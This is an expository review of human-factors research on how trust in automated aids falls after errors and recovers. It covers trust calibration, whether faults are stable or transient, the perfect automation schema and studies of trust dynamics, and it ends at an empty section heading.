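# Explaining automation failures: how saying whether an error is stable or transient affects the recovery of trust

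## Trust, reliance and the kinds of failure

Automation is technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process. Much of it aids a person who stays responsible for the outcome and decides whether to accept what the machine recommends or does. Autopilots, alarms, driver assistance and AI assistants can all work this way. Any of them can make an error, after which the user has to judge whether the aid is still worth following. Researchers who study failure explanations ask whether people make this judgment better when they learn what caused the error and how long the cause will last.

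Suppose a camera and a program on an inspection line examine each part and mark it sound or defective. The program is right 95% of the time. An inspector sees the same parts and makes the final decision; on her own, she would be right 85% of the time. The program then passes a part with an obvious crack, and she has to decide whether to follow it on the next part.

She can learn very little from the error alone, because the cracked part looks the same to her whether or not the program has become less accurate. A program that is right 95% of the time has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake in any twenty parts. If nothing has changed, following the program leads to 5 errors per hundred parts and ignoring it leads to 15, so she should follow it. If a scratch on the lens has cut the program's accuracy to 70%, following it leads to 30 errors per hundred parts, and she should stop.

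### Trust and reliance

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an aid will help the user achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the user is vulnerable. Reliance is behavior, such as accepting the aid's answer or leaving it switched on. Whether trust leads to reliance depends on the user's workload, the effort of engaging the aid, the time available and the user's confidence in doing the job alone. An inspector may trust an inspection program and still check every part herself because her supervisor insists on it. In one study they reviewed, errors by a car navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a city they knew well, where they had more confidence in themselves.

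Misuse is relying on an aid more than its reliability warrants, and disuse is relying on it less than its reliability warrants. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

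Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, tied misuse and disuse to what a rational user would do, which is to follow the aid whenever that maximises gains or minimises losses. In one experiment, people saw about 200 slides of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. A detector that was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time gave its verdict before they answered. People's error rate was 0.27 when the detector was wrong, which Dzindolet and colleagues took as misuse, and 0.13 when it was right, which they took as disuse. These measures are rough, because a person who ignored the detector altogether would still make errors on both sets of slides. The gap between the two rates suggests that the detector's advice influenced people's answers.

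In related experiments with the same kind of slides, students gave their own answers before seeing the detector's. They then chose which set of answers would earn them cafeteria coupons. Even among those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own answers. Changing the procedure was therefore enough to turn overuse of an aid into neglect of it. Simply raising trust would have helped the second group but harmed the first.

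### Calibrated trust, and trust that keeps up

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds that level and tends to lead to misuse, while distrust falls below it and tends to lead to disuse. Their advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) applies the same scheme to the false statements that language models produce, where overtrust means accepting those statements without checking them.

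Trust can match reliability by luck. Someone might correctly expect 95% accuracy from the inspection program because its maker has a good name. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) therefore adds a causal condition from earlier work, that trust is calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. This matters in practice because trust based on the maker's name will not fall when a scratched lens makes the program less accurate.

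Lee and See use the term temporal specificity for how closely a person's trust keeps up with changes in what an aid can do. These changes include breakdowns, repairs and shifts in the situation that make the same aid better or worse at its job. Trust with high temporal specificity follows moment-to-moment changes, while trust with low temporal specificity reflects only long-term ones, so the user keeps following an aid after it has degraded and later keeps avoiding it after it has recovered. Lee and See liken this effect to a time delay, which makes reliance unstable.

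The inspector's trust should follow the program's reliability, but she sees only its right and wrong answers, which are noisy evidence of it. If she lowers her trust after every mistake, she will be reacting mostly to chance, but if she waits for a pattern, she may wait a long time. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* concerns this problem, with data from 60 people whose aids began at 75% or 90% reliability and then, without any alert, either stayed there or fell by 5% or 10%. Over twenty trials, a fall from 90% to 85% raises the expected number of errors from two to three, which few people could tell from bad luck. A user can learn of such a change much sooner from a true statement of the cause than from a long run of outcomes.

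### How long, how widely and where

A user can learn three separate things about a cause: its duration, its scope and its locus.

Duration is how long the cause of a failure lasts. A car radio that crackles under a bridge has a transient problem, which passes without repair. A flat tyre is a stable problem, because it stays flat until somebody fixes it. Intermittent problems are harder to classify. A lamp with a loose wire may flicker when someone crosses the room and then burn steadily for an hour, even though the wire is loose the whole time.

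Engineers make the same division. FAME's *Fault* (2025), a European glossary entry on faults in automated driving, follows the ISO 26262 standard in listing permanent, intermittent and transient faults, and notes that an intermittent fault can arise when a component is about to break down. A fault that looks transient may therefore be the early stage of a permanent one. Suppose a loose cable spoils one in five of the inspection camera's pictures at random, and the program is right on all the others. After an error, the inspector still has a 33% chance of seeing five correct answers in a row and an 11% chance of seeing ten, either of which would feel like a recovery.

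Lee and See make a similar distinction between chronic failures, such as a software bug, and acute ones, after which the automation returns to its earlier capability. However, their example of an acute failure is a maintenance problem that somebody repairs. It is better to keep "transient" for causes that pass on their own, because the user can wait those out, whereas with a repairable fault she needs to know whether it has been fixed.

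Scope is the range of tasks or conditions in which the cause produces errors. A dead 7 key on a pocket calculator affects only the sums that need a 7, while a flat battery affects all of them. Scope is independent of duration, so a stable cause can still be narrow. If the inspection camera always fails in glare, glare falls on 5 in every 100 parts, and the program makes no other mistakes, its accuracy is 95% overall, but 100% without glare and 0% with it. An inspector who always follows the program makes 5 errors per 100 parts, and one who ignores it and works at her usual 85% accuracy makes 15. If she follows it except in glare, where she uses her own judgement with the same 85% accuracy, she makes fewer than one on average.

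People can be this selective in their trust, at least under some conditions. In the process-control studies that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. Lee and See call this functional specificity and say its degree depends on the operators' goals and the information they receive. An inspector who does not know that glare caused the error cannot limit her distrust to cases of glare. She may even take the single error as proof that the program is worthless, a reaction known as all-or-none thinking.

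Locus is whether the cause lies inside or outside the system. A kitchen scale may give a wrong weight because its spring has worn out, an internal cause, or because it is standing on thick carpet, an external cause that the cook can fix by moving the scale. Locus is harder to pin down than duration or scope, because an external condition often causes a failure only when the system has an internal weakness. Glare from a window may cause a camera to fail, for example, but a better camera would cope with it. Users may not care about the distinction. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, point out that an engineer may not count sensors and motors as part of the automation, while operators see any loss of function as the automation failing. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, discusses the limits of the idea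 of an automation failure as the boundaries of the system expand.

The locus of a fault, inside or outside the machine, does not determine how long the fault lasts. A carpet is outside the scale, but it will distort the weight for as long as the scale stands on it. Attribution theory, the psychology of how people explain events, also separates locus from duration. Some engineering usage encourages people to confuse the two. Lecturers at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany, for example, call a temporary fault transient when an accident outside the system causes it and intermittent when the accident is internal (HPI, 2014).

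The duration of an error can easily mislead. Van Paassen and colleagues describe how, on Qantas flight 72, some data points travelled through the aircraft's electronics with the wrong label. The computers briefly misread the angle at which the wing met the air, and the misreadings got past the checks on the data because they were so short. Each disturbance was momentary, but the weakness in the checking algorithm existed before the flight and would not have gone away with time.

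### Known limitations and malfunctions

Van Paassen and colleagues distinguish basic failures, such as wear, breakage and maintenance mistakes, from design-induced failures, in which the equipment functions as programmed but meets a situation that its designers did not foresee. In their example of a design-induced failure, a device on a Boeing 737 MAX opened the cockpit door as intended when the cabin lost pressure, but the door slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it.

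Researchers disagree about how much of this to count as automation failure. Skraaning and Jamieson, in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), argue that definitions that are too narrow or too broad both limit what models of human performance can explain, and they use three aviation events to challenge narrow definitions. For a user deciding whether to follow an aid, it is more useful to distinguish failures by whether anyone knew about the problem beforehand. The maker can cover a known limitation, such as the camera's trouble with glare, in training, and the system can announce it whenever the light is wrong. A malfunction comes without warning and can be explained only after a person or a monitoring circuit has detected it. The cockpit door case is like a malfunction in this respect, although nothing had broken. Once the designers know about the problem, it becomes a known limitation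 that they can announce or remove.

Knowing about a fault in advance seems to matter because users can work around an error they can foresee. Lee and See report that people rely on faulty automation if they already know about the fault, and that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large constant error did.

Announcing a limitation does not guarantee calibrated trust, though. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people in Britain each judge 15 predictions from a program that classifies skin lesions. Participants received one of five introductions, one of which warned that slight rotation, blurring or a change of brightness in the picture could change the prediction a great deal. The researchers measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and the program's actual performance. Only the introduction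 with the warning reliably affected calibration, and only in ratings of individual predictions, not in a general trust questionnaire. Even in those ratings, trust differed significantly from that of the least-informed group on only three of six performance benchmarks.

The set of cases that people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well their case-by-case trust was calibrated, and the introductions added about 3%. Part of this difference comes from the method, because the program was more accurate on some sets than on others. A person who gave every prediction the same rating would look well calibrated on one set and badly calibrated on another. Still, the warning was general and didn't specify which of the 15 pictures it applied to, so people had to work that out for themselves.

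### Bringing trust back, and to what level

An explanation given after an error should be judged by whether it restores trust and whether it restores it to the right level. Suppose that after the cracked part, the inspector expects the program to be right only 70% of the time. She then reads in a message that a temporary camera fault caused the error and has cleared, and her expectation returns to 95%. If the fault has cleared, the message has corrected a mistaken loss of trust. If the real cause is the scratched lens and the program is now right 70% of the time, her low expectation was accurate and the message has led her into misuse.

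Her trust rises by the same amount in both cases. An experimenter who keeps the aid's reliability fixed, gives half the participants an explanation and compares their trust ratings can therefore answer the first question but may learn nothing about the second. The second requires an independent standard for how much people ought to trust the aid. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, the typical test is to vary the system's trustworthiness and measure how much people rely on it. This measures behaviour rather than attitude, and a user may rely on an aid for reasons other than trust. A trust questionnaire avoids this problem, but nobody can say which score out of seven matches an accuracy of 95%. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed attempts to calibrate trust and concluded that the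 way researchers measure calibration often limits what their results can show.

The right level of trust may also be lower than it was before the error. If the cause is a scratched lens, a good explanation would leave the inspector trusting the program less than she did that morning, and her trust should stay lower until someone replaces the lens.

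## Whether one error makes people reject an aid

Many researchers would expect the inspector to overreact to the cracked part. They think people come to a new aid already believing that automation is close to perfect, a belief called the perfect automation schema. According to this theory, an error clashes with the belief, so users notice and remember it. They then conclude that the aid is broken and stop using it, even if it is still more accurate than they are. There is good evidence that people often expect a great deal of machines, but the evidence that a single error makes them give up on one is much more mixed.

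### Where the idea came from

Dzindolet and colleagues asked people to predict how many mistakes an aid would make in helping them search 200 slides for a hidden soldier. Half expected help from an automatic detector, and half expected to see a previous participant's answers. The researchers told both groups that their aid was not perfect. On average, people predicted about 14 errors from the detector (93% accuracy) and 46 from the previous participant (77% accuracy).

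In later experiments with nearly 275 students, Dzindolet and colleagues found that the students favoured automated aids over human ones in questionnaires, but were more likely to neglect a useful automated aid than a useful human one in the task itself. They explained this by assuming that the students held a perfect automation schema, so that a machine's errors counted more heavily against it than a human aid's errors would. They inferred the schema from the pattern of results, and nobody had yet measured it in individuals.

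People also ignore aids for reasons unrelated to errors. When students in one of the soldier experiments explained why they had relied on their own answers, 17% of those with an automated aid and 44% of those with a human one said they felt obliged to rely on themselves. One student thought it was fairer to earn coupons through their own performance.

*Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust* (Madhavan and Wiegmann, 2007) built the schema into a broader model, which predicts that users will judge a machine's failures more harshly than a human partner's. One reason is that people see automation as more invariant than human beings, as *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) puts it. They tend to assume a stable cause when a machine errs and a transient one when a person does. A colleague who misses a crack may be tired, and will probably do better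 after a break, but a program will run the same code on the next part, so its mistake looks like a sign of a lasting defect.

This assumption is often reasonable, since a program with a bug will usually repeat its mistake under the same conditions. The inspector is mistaken only if she also assumes the bug affects every part, because a stable fault can be as limited as the trouble with glare.

*Learning From the Slips of Others* describes a first failure effect, in which the first error a user sees has a lasting influence on how they deal with the aid. Users also notice errors more on tasks they could easily do themselves. Missing the obvious crack is therefore a particularly damaging mistake for the inspection program, although a part that is easy for a person to judge may be hard for a camera.

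Users who give too much weight to errors should underestimate their aids. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often do underestimate imperfect automation, and suggests the schema as a possible cause. In a study that *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* cites, one pilot thought that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch a system off and lose its benefits. This support is only anecdotal, because the pilot was predicting what others would do.

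### High expectations and all-or-none thinking

The schema combines the belief that automation rarely makes mistakes with the belief that automation must be broken if it makes one. The two are easy to confuse, but they work differently, as the inspector's case shows.

Suppose she thinks there is a 2% chance that the lens has a scratch, which would cut the program's accuracy to 70%. She then sees one error. Her conclusion should depend on how often she thinks the program errs when nothing is wrong with it:

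| Error rate she expects from a sound program | Chance of a scratch after one error | Accuracy she should now expect |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 92% |
| 1% | 38% | 88% |
| 0% | 100% | 70% |

Her own accuracy is 85%, so in the first two cases she should keep following the program. High expectations make her much more suspicious after an error, but not enough to reject the program. A single error proves a fault to her only if she believes a sound program never errs. Someone who thinks a faulty program is worthless, rather than 70% accurate, would lose even more trust.

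In *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues (2015) developed a questionnaire that measures the two beliefs separately. Its high expectations scale measures how well people think automation performs, and its all-or-none scale measures the belief that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. In two studies, people completed the questionnaire, worked with imperfect aids and reported their trust.

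The two scores were only weakly correlated, so people who had high expectations of automation did not necessarily think an error made it useless. All-or-none thinking was associated with larger losses of trust after errors, but high expectations were not. Merritt and colleagues concluded that the two might be separate constructs and that the all-or-none scale measured the schema better.

This fits poorly with the original theory, in which trust collapses because people expect a lot of the aid and are disappointed by the error. It also conflicts with the table, where someone who expects a 1% error rate loses more trust than someone who expects 5%. People with high expectations may be more likely to treat an error as a fluke, which would offset some of their disappointment, but the questionnaire cannot show whether they do.

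### Later tests of the scale

Other researchers then found almost the reverse pattern. They ran two studies with a simulator for working with robots and a third with F-16 pilots, whose aircraft have a system that takes control when a collision with the ground is imminent. In all three, people with higher expectations trusted the machine more, and all-or-none thinking had no positive relationship with trust. The results are compatible because Merritt and colleagues predicted how far trust fell after errors, whereas these researchers examined how much people trusted the machine overall. High expectations could raise trust from the start without affecting how people react to a mistake.

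That explanation doesn't cover everything. *Trust in the Danger Zone*, a study of people's confidence in a robot's threat assessments, also found that all-or-none thinking and a negative attitude toward interacting with robots were among the most robust predictors of lower overall trust. The authors point out that a robot making security decisions from incomplete information will probably make errors, and that people who expect perfection from it are likely to lose trust quickly.

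High expectations may even help people calibrate their trust. In a baggage-screening experiment, 225 people searched 200 X-ray images for weapons using an aid whose reliability varied. Those who most expected automation to be trustworthy were more sensitive to changes in what the aid could do. Alarcon (2021), in *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions*, a report for the US Air Force, describes this sensitivity as useful when reliability improves and harmful when it seems to decline. But if the aid really has become worse, well-calibrated trust should fall quickly.

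Gibson, Capiola and colleagues (2022) noted that the questionnaire had poor internal consistency, meaning that people's answers to questions about the same belief did not agree very well. Inconsistent answers add noise to the score, which makes a real relationship look weaker. If the true correlation between all-or-none thinking and loss of trust were 0.40, a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.5 would show a correlation of about 0.28, and one with a reliability of 0.8 would show about 0.36, even if the researchers measured trust perfectly.

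Gibson and colleagues wrote new questions, which were acceptably reliable in two studies. Like Merritt and colleagues, they analysed the two factors separately to see the role of each. The new scales were about as good as the old ones at predicting how trustworthy people found a system, whether they intended to rely on it and whether they endorsed its use. Better measurement therefore did not reveal a much stronger effect, at least on these three outcomes. None of the three measures the drop in trust after an error, where all-or-none thinking ought to matter most.

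### Do people forgive machines less than they forgive other people?

If people see machine errors as permanent and human errors as lapses, they should lose more trust in a machine than in a person who makes the same mistake. Alarcon describes an experiment that fits this prediction. People worked out the next number in a pattern, with suggestions from a computer, an avatar or a human. They trusted the computer more at first, but when its reliability fell, they lost trust in it faster than in the other two.

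Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023) got a different result in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*. Their participants did a simulated medical X-ray task online, with support that the researchers attributed to an AI, a human expert or a human novice. Each participant had perfect support, then imperfect, then perfect again. The researchers measured participants' trust and behaviour, and how reliable they thought the support was.

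People trusted the expert most, the AI less and the novice least, and they ranked their reliability in the same order. Trust formed, fell after the failures and then recovered, as it usually does. Forgiveness did not differ between the three. Rieger and colleagues concluded that people hold an *imperfect* automation schema, meaning that they expect less of an AI than of a human expert.

Rieger's participants trusted the AI more than the novice, which helps to explain why earlier studies came out differently. In the soldier experiments, the human aid was a previous participant, presumably no expert at finding soldiers on slides, and people expected more of the detector than of that person. Whether people prefer the machine seems to depend on how skilled they think the human is, and it can also depend on what the machine is for. In a related study, participants favoured human support over both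 an AI and a simpler decision-support system, but preferred the technical systems when the task was to assess the participants themselves.

The result on forgiveness is harder to reconcile with the theory, which predicts a difference that Rieger and colleagues did not find. This does not prove that people forgive all three equally, since the experiment could have missed a small difference. It also does not rule out all-or-none thinking in some people. If a fifth of people treat any error as proof that an adviser is useless, whether the adviser is a machine or a doctor, average forgiveness would be the same for both.

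Results varied widely across Alarcon's own experiments. Participants lent money to a "runner", who collected boxes in a virtual maze and then sent money back. The runner was presented as either a human or a robot, but its actions were pre-recorded. It behaved well in the first two rounds, let the participant down in the third and fourth, and behaved well again in the fifth. The project collected data from 953 people online and 204 in person, across several studies.

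In the first study, the runner returned less than it had promised, with no indication of why, and people reacted similarly to the human and the robot. In a later study, also in person, some participants watched the runner bump into buildings and miss boxes. Ratings of trustworthiness then fell further for the robot than for the human. The amount people lent also fell, but no further for the robot than for the human. When Alarcon repeated the comparison online, the human's ratings fell further than the robot's.

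Alarcon suggests that the schema affects people's judgments only when they can see why they were let down. If so, telling people that an aid failed because it was incompetent could do more harm than giving no reason. However, Alarcon proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it does not account for the online study, where people also saw poor performance but judged the human more harshly. All-or-none thinking did predict how steeply people's ratings of the robot's goodwill fell. The report is inconsistent about whether it also predicted the fall in ratings of ability, which matter more to someone deciding whether to follow an aid.

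A more recent experiment contradicts the theory. In *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (Guo, 2026), people built figures from blocks with guidance from either a human or a humanlike robot in the same room. The partner gave good guidance in the first round and made a deliberate mistake in the second. The human lost more trust than the robot, contrary to Guo's prediction. People had trusted the human more to begin with, so there was more trust to lose. This was a small master's project, and a robot with a face and a voice may not prompt the same beliefs as an inspection program, but the result does not support the idea that people are generally harsher on machines.

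People who lose the same amount of trust in a machine and in a person may still change their behaviour more towards the machine. *The dynamics of trust* compared automation with human partners in simulated process control. Operators' trust was related to how they allocated tasks in both cases, but the relationship was weaker with human partners. An operator might therefore take tasks away from an automated controller after an error, but let a colleague who made the same error keep them.

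### Algorithm aversion and its limits

Psychologists study a similar reaction called algorithm aversion. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) credits Dietvorst and colleagues with identifying it, and defines it as a tendency to lose confidence in algorithms faster than in humans after seeing both make the same mistakes. The perfect automation schema is only one possible explanation of this reaction, because someone who dislikes leaving decisions to a machine could react the same way without having expected perfection.

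Researchers also use the term "algorithm aversion" for reluctance that people have before seeing any error. Three preregistered studies with 4,566 people found that consumers were unwilling to adopt self-driving cars unless the cars met extremely high safety standards. The researchers attributed this partly to algorithm aversion and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. Such people would avoid the technology even if they had never seen it fail, so explaining a particular error could do little to change their minds.

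Results on advice in general are mixed. Some studies find that people trust algorithms less than human advisers, and others find that people trust algorithms more, which is called algorithm appreciation. Much evidence also shows that people follow automation when they should not. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* cites reviews in which people were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision when an AI gave them wrong advice. Part of the reason may be that users often fail to notice errors, so those errors don't reduce their trust.

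People can also see a failure clearly and carry on as before. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days. They could control each of three subsystems by hand or leave it to the automation, and one subsystem failed from time to time. Once people had chosen manual or automatic control, they rarely switched during that session, even after a failure. Some consistently preferred manual control and others automation.

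People may also lose trust in other systems when one fails. In process-control experiments, operators' distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent controllers. Any sign of incompetence in a component lowered their trust in it, even when the plant's overall performance did not suffer. Unlike these operators, users of commercial software often cannot see which parts of a system are independent.

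Whether one aid's error is a good reason to distrust other aids depends on the cause. If one inspection camera fails because of a scratched lens, the inspector has no reason to distrust the camera on the next line. If it fails because its program cannot handle glare, and both cameras run the same program, she should distrust both in glare. She can tell these cases apart only if she knows what caused the failure.

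### How many people think this way

We don't yet know what proportion of users are all-or-none thinkers, because the questionnaires measure how strongly a person holds the belief and have no established cutoff for who counts as having it. The experiments make it unlikely that most people abandon an aid after one error, since trust usually recovers when good performance returns, and the operators of the orange juice plant seldom changed how they worked. It is more plausible that a minority react very strongly and the others lose a moderate amount of trust.

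That minority is also hard to identify in advance. High expectations are a poor guide because they are only weakly related to all-or-none thinking. The questionnaire is the most direct guide, but its predictions vary between studies. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) takes a broader approach and sorts people by how their trust changes over time.

An average trust score can hide such a minority. Suppose that after an error, one person in five loses four points on a seven-point scale and everyone else loses a quarter of a point. The average loss is one point, the same as if everyone had lost one point. A designer who saw only the average might conclude that users had become slightly more cautious, when a fifth of them had almost given up on the aid.

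This matters when researchers test explanations. In that example, an explanation that halved the loss of trust among people who reacted strongly, and did nothing for the others, would raise average trust by 0.4 points. The average would rise by the same amount if an explanation raised everybody's trust by 0.4 points, including that of people who had lost very little and might now trust the aid too much. To distinguish these effects, researchers need to measure each person's trust before and after the error, and report how much the changes vary as well as their average.

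Averaging answers to different kinds of question causes a similar problem. In Guo's experiment, people's willingness to rely on the robot seemed to return to its starting level after the mistake, but the gap between the robot and the human on that measure widened again. Meanwhile, ratings of the robot's goodwill moved closer to the human's. A single trust score would have hidden that the two gaps changed in opposite directions.

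## How trust falls and returns when nothing is explained

After a brief failure, trust usually drops at once and recovers over the next few uses of the aid, even if nobody tells the user what went wrong. It recovers more slowly after a long run of errors, and trust in an aid that was poor from the start may never rise. This pattern is the baseline for judging any explanation. An explanation can improve on it by restoring justified trust sooner, or by keeping trust low while the fault remains.

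### The pasteurisation plant

Lee and Moray observed this pattern in 1992 with a simulated pasteurisation plant, as described in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021). Participants ran two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or leave it to the automation. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, rating their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. Trust rose slightly while the pumps worked and fell sharply when pump faults occurred on trials 26 and 40.

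A faulty pump still ran but delivered a different amount than the operator had set. The experiment included both transient and continuous faults. Lee (1992) reported in a doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, that the effects of both spread over several trials. According to Lee and See, trust fell and then recovered after a transient fault, but with a continuous fault it fell until the operators understood the problem and learned to work around it.

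Trust can recover while the aid is still faulty, and this may be justified. An operator who has learned that a pump always delivers 20% too little can set it 25% higher to get the right amount. She couldn't correct the error this way if it changed from one moment to the next.

### The trust transfer function

Lee and Moray condensed their results into an equation that they called a trust transfer function. Engineers use transfer functions to describe how an input to a system affects its output over time, such as how a turn of the steering wheel changes a car's direction. In this case the inputs are faults and the plant's performance, and the output is the operator's trust. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a report for the US Air Force, give the equation with its estimated values, which come to:

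trust now = 0.57 × trust on the last trial − 0.74 × fault now + 0.30 × fault on the last trial + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × performance on the last trial

Trust ranges from 1 to 10. Performance is the plant's output as a percentage of the best possible. The fault term is 0 when the pump works and 1, 2, 3 or 4 for average errors of 15%, 20%, 30% or 35%, respectively.

The first term gives trust its memory, because 57% of any gain or loss carries over to the next trial. The third term has a plus sign because operators regain much of their trust as soon as the fault disappears. Suppose the largest fault strikes and the plant's performance somehow stays the same. The equation then gives these losses of trust, in points on the ten-point scale:

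| | Fault on one trial | Fault on five trials in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Last trial with the fault | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| First trial without it | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Second trial without it | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Third trial without it | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Most of the drop in trust happens as soon as a fault occurs. Most of that trust returns as soon as the fault is over, but the rest takes several trials to recover. The actual drop would be larger than the fault alone would cause, because a severe fault also harms performance, which has its own effect on trust.

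Lee and Moray tried adding earlier trials to the equation, but this did not improve the fit. Moray told Raeth and Reising that people in the experiment therefore looked no more than one trial back. Older events still affect trust indirectly, since they shaped the trust that carries over from the last trial.

In an equation of this kind, trust also falls and recovers at the same rate. If a long fault takes three trials to do most of its damage, trust takes three trials to recover. Lee and See point out that real trust may instead respond more slowly to a change in one direction than in the other, which they call hysteresis. Riley, whose experiments Raeth and Reising drew on, similarly suggested that pilots would switch off a failed aid quickly but switch it back on more slowly after it recovered.

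### Why recovery takes time

The equation describes the delay but does not explain it. Trust may return slowly partly because the user cannot tell at first whether the fault has gone. In the earlier example, one error raised the inspector's estimate of the chance of a scratched lens from 2% to 11%. Each correct answer then lowers her estimate only a little, because a machine with a scratched lens would still get 70% of answers right. She needs six correct answers in a row to get back to 2%. Careful reasoning would therefore restore trust gradually, so a gradual recovery alone does not show that people hold a grudge against the machine.

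The same caution applies to the common finding that one failure lowers trust by more than one success raises it. Yang and colleagues confirmed this with 75 people who tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier. On each of 40 trials, participants chose between two pictures, received a recommendation from an aid, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid, which was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

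Yang and colleagues call the stronger effect of failures a negativity bias, but a fairly reliable aid's failures ought to count for more than its successes because they are rarer and so carry more information. Someone who has seen an aid give 16 right answers out of 20 would estimate its accuracy at 80%. The next answer would lower that estimate by about four percentage points if it were wrong, but raise it by only about one if it were right. To show a bias, researchers would have to find that trust fell by more than this kind of calculation justifies.

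Two of their other results are harder to defend as good reasoning. After the aid made an error, trust fell further if the participant's final answer was also wrong than if the participant had overruled the aid, although the advice was equally bad in both cases. This is outcome bias, or judging a decision by its result. Trust also rose more after good advice if participants had first chosen the wrong picture. There was weaker evidence that bad advice lowered trust more when their first choice had been right. Participants seem to have rated both the aid's accuracy and how much it had helped or hurt them on that trial.

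Trust may also recover slowly because people who stop using an aid stop seeing it work. Lee and See note that an operator can watch an aid highlight possible targets without acting on its suggestions, but cannot see how well an automatic pump controller works while running the pump by hand. They suggest this is one reason trust in the pasteurisation plant did not recover fully when the automation improved. A small difference in initial trust could then grow into a large one, because an operator who leaves the controller on sees it succeed and trusts it more, while one who takes over never learns that the fault has cleared.

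In Lee's later experiments, a model combining trust, self-confidence and each operator's general leaning for or against automation accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. Operators also checked automation more often when they did not trust it. Checking lets a distrustful user discover that an aid has recovered, as long as the aid is still running.

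### Isolated errors and runs of errors

Trust depends on the pattern of errors as well as their number. *Trust in and use of automation* (Itoh, Abe and Tanaka, 1999) compared continuous malfunctions with isolated ones. Continuous malfunctions reduced trust significantly, and operators eventually stopped relying on the automation even in conditions it could easily handle. The longer the run of malfunctions, the longer they went without relying on it.

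Isolated malfunctions did not significantly reduce trust. After one or a few, some operators stopped relying on the automation when the task was difficult for it, but trust returned quickly once the automation worked normally. Operators seemed to react less to isolated malfunctions as they experienced more of them.

The transfer function predicts a much smaller difference. In the table above, a five-trial fault delays recovery by little more than one trial compared with a one-trial fault. The function cannot represent an operator who stops using the automation and does not go back to it.

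Abe, Itoh and Tanaka (2000), in *Dynamics of Trust in Automated Systems Dependent on Occurrence Patterns of Malfunctions*, found that successive malfunctions reduced trust, while malfunctions at intervals had little effect. They kept the total failure rate the same, so the number of errors cannot explain the difference. They judged trust partly from how long people took to decide and how often they intervened, so their results may reflect caution as much as attitude. In a second experiment, experienced operators quickly regained trust after a run of malfunctions, whereas the trust of less experienced operators fluctuated before it settled.

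People in these experiments behaved as if a run of errors pointed to a lasting fault and a single error to a passing one. That is a sensible guess when nobody explains the cause, but it is wrong for intermittent faults such as the inspection camera's loose cable. That fault leaves the program less accurate than the inspector, at 80% against her 85%, but a correct answer follows four out of five of its errors. The errors will therefore look to her like the isolated slips that operators forgave and gradually stopped reacting to.

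### Two swerves on a motorway

The most detailed recent record of trust recovering comes from a driving simulator study. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) tested 40 drivers with little or no experience of automated driving. The simulated car steered and kept its speed on a motorway while the drivers, who could watch YouTube on a tablet, remained responsible for safety. Nobody told them about the system's limitations.

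Each driver completed three drives of about 15 minutes, and the failures came in the third. The car swerved strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds, and did so again about 5 kilometres later. Both swerves came early in the drive for half the drivers and late for the other half. The researchers asked drivers eight times during the drive to rate their current trust in the system from 1 to 7.

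Trust fell by about a third after the first swerve. Among the 20 drivers with early failures, it had already risen significantly 10 seconds after the second swerve ended. It kept rising over the next ratings and recovered fully by the end of the drive. The drivers also watched the road more after the failure, then returned to about their earlier level. Unlike trust, this monitoring rose and fell equally quickly. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) also found that malfunctions in automated driving lowered trust only temporarily, and trust recovered in Rieger and colleagues' medical X-ray task.

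Ebinger and colleagues interpret the recovery as a sign that drivers matched their trust to what the car could do. Whether they did depends on what caused the swerves, which the drivers had no way of knowing. A full return of trust was correct if the fault was transient, but not if it was a lasting one such as a loose connection, because the car might then swerve again at any moment. The drivers had just seen the car leave its lane twice in 33 kilometres, and about ten minutes of good driving is weak evidence that a lasting fault has gone.

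The earlier drives may also have affected the result. In the second drive, every participant drove through heavy rain while the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking. They had therefore seen automated steering make small errors before the third drive, although the researchers told them that each drive used a different version of the system. Drivers who had experienced only perfect steering might have reacted more strongly.

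### When the aid improves and trust does not

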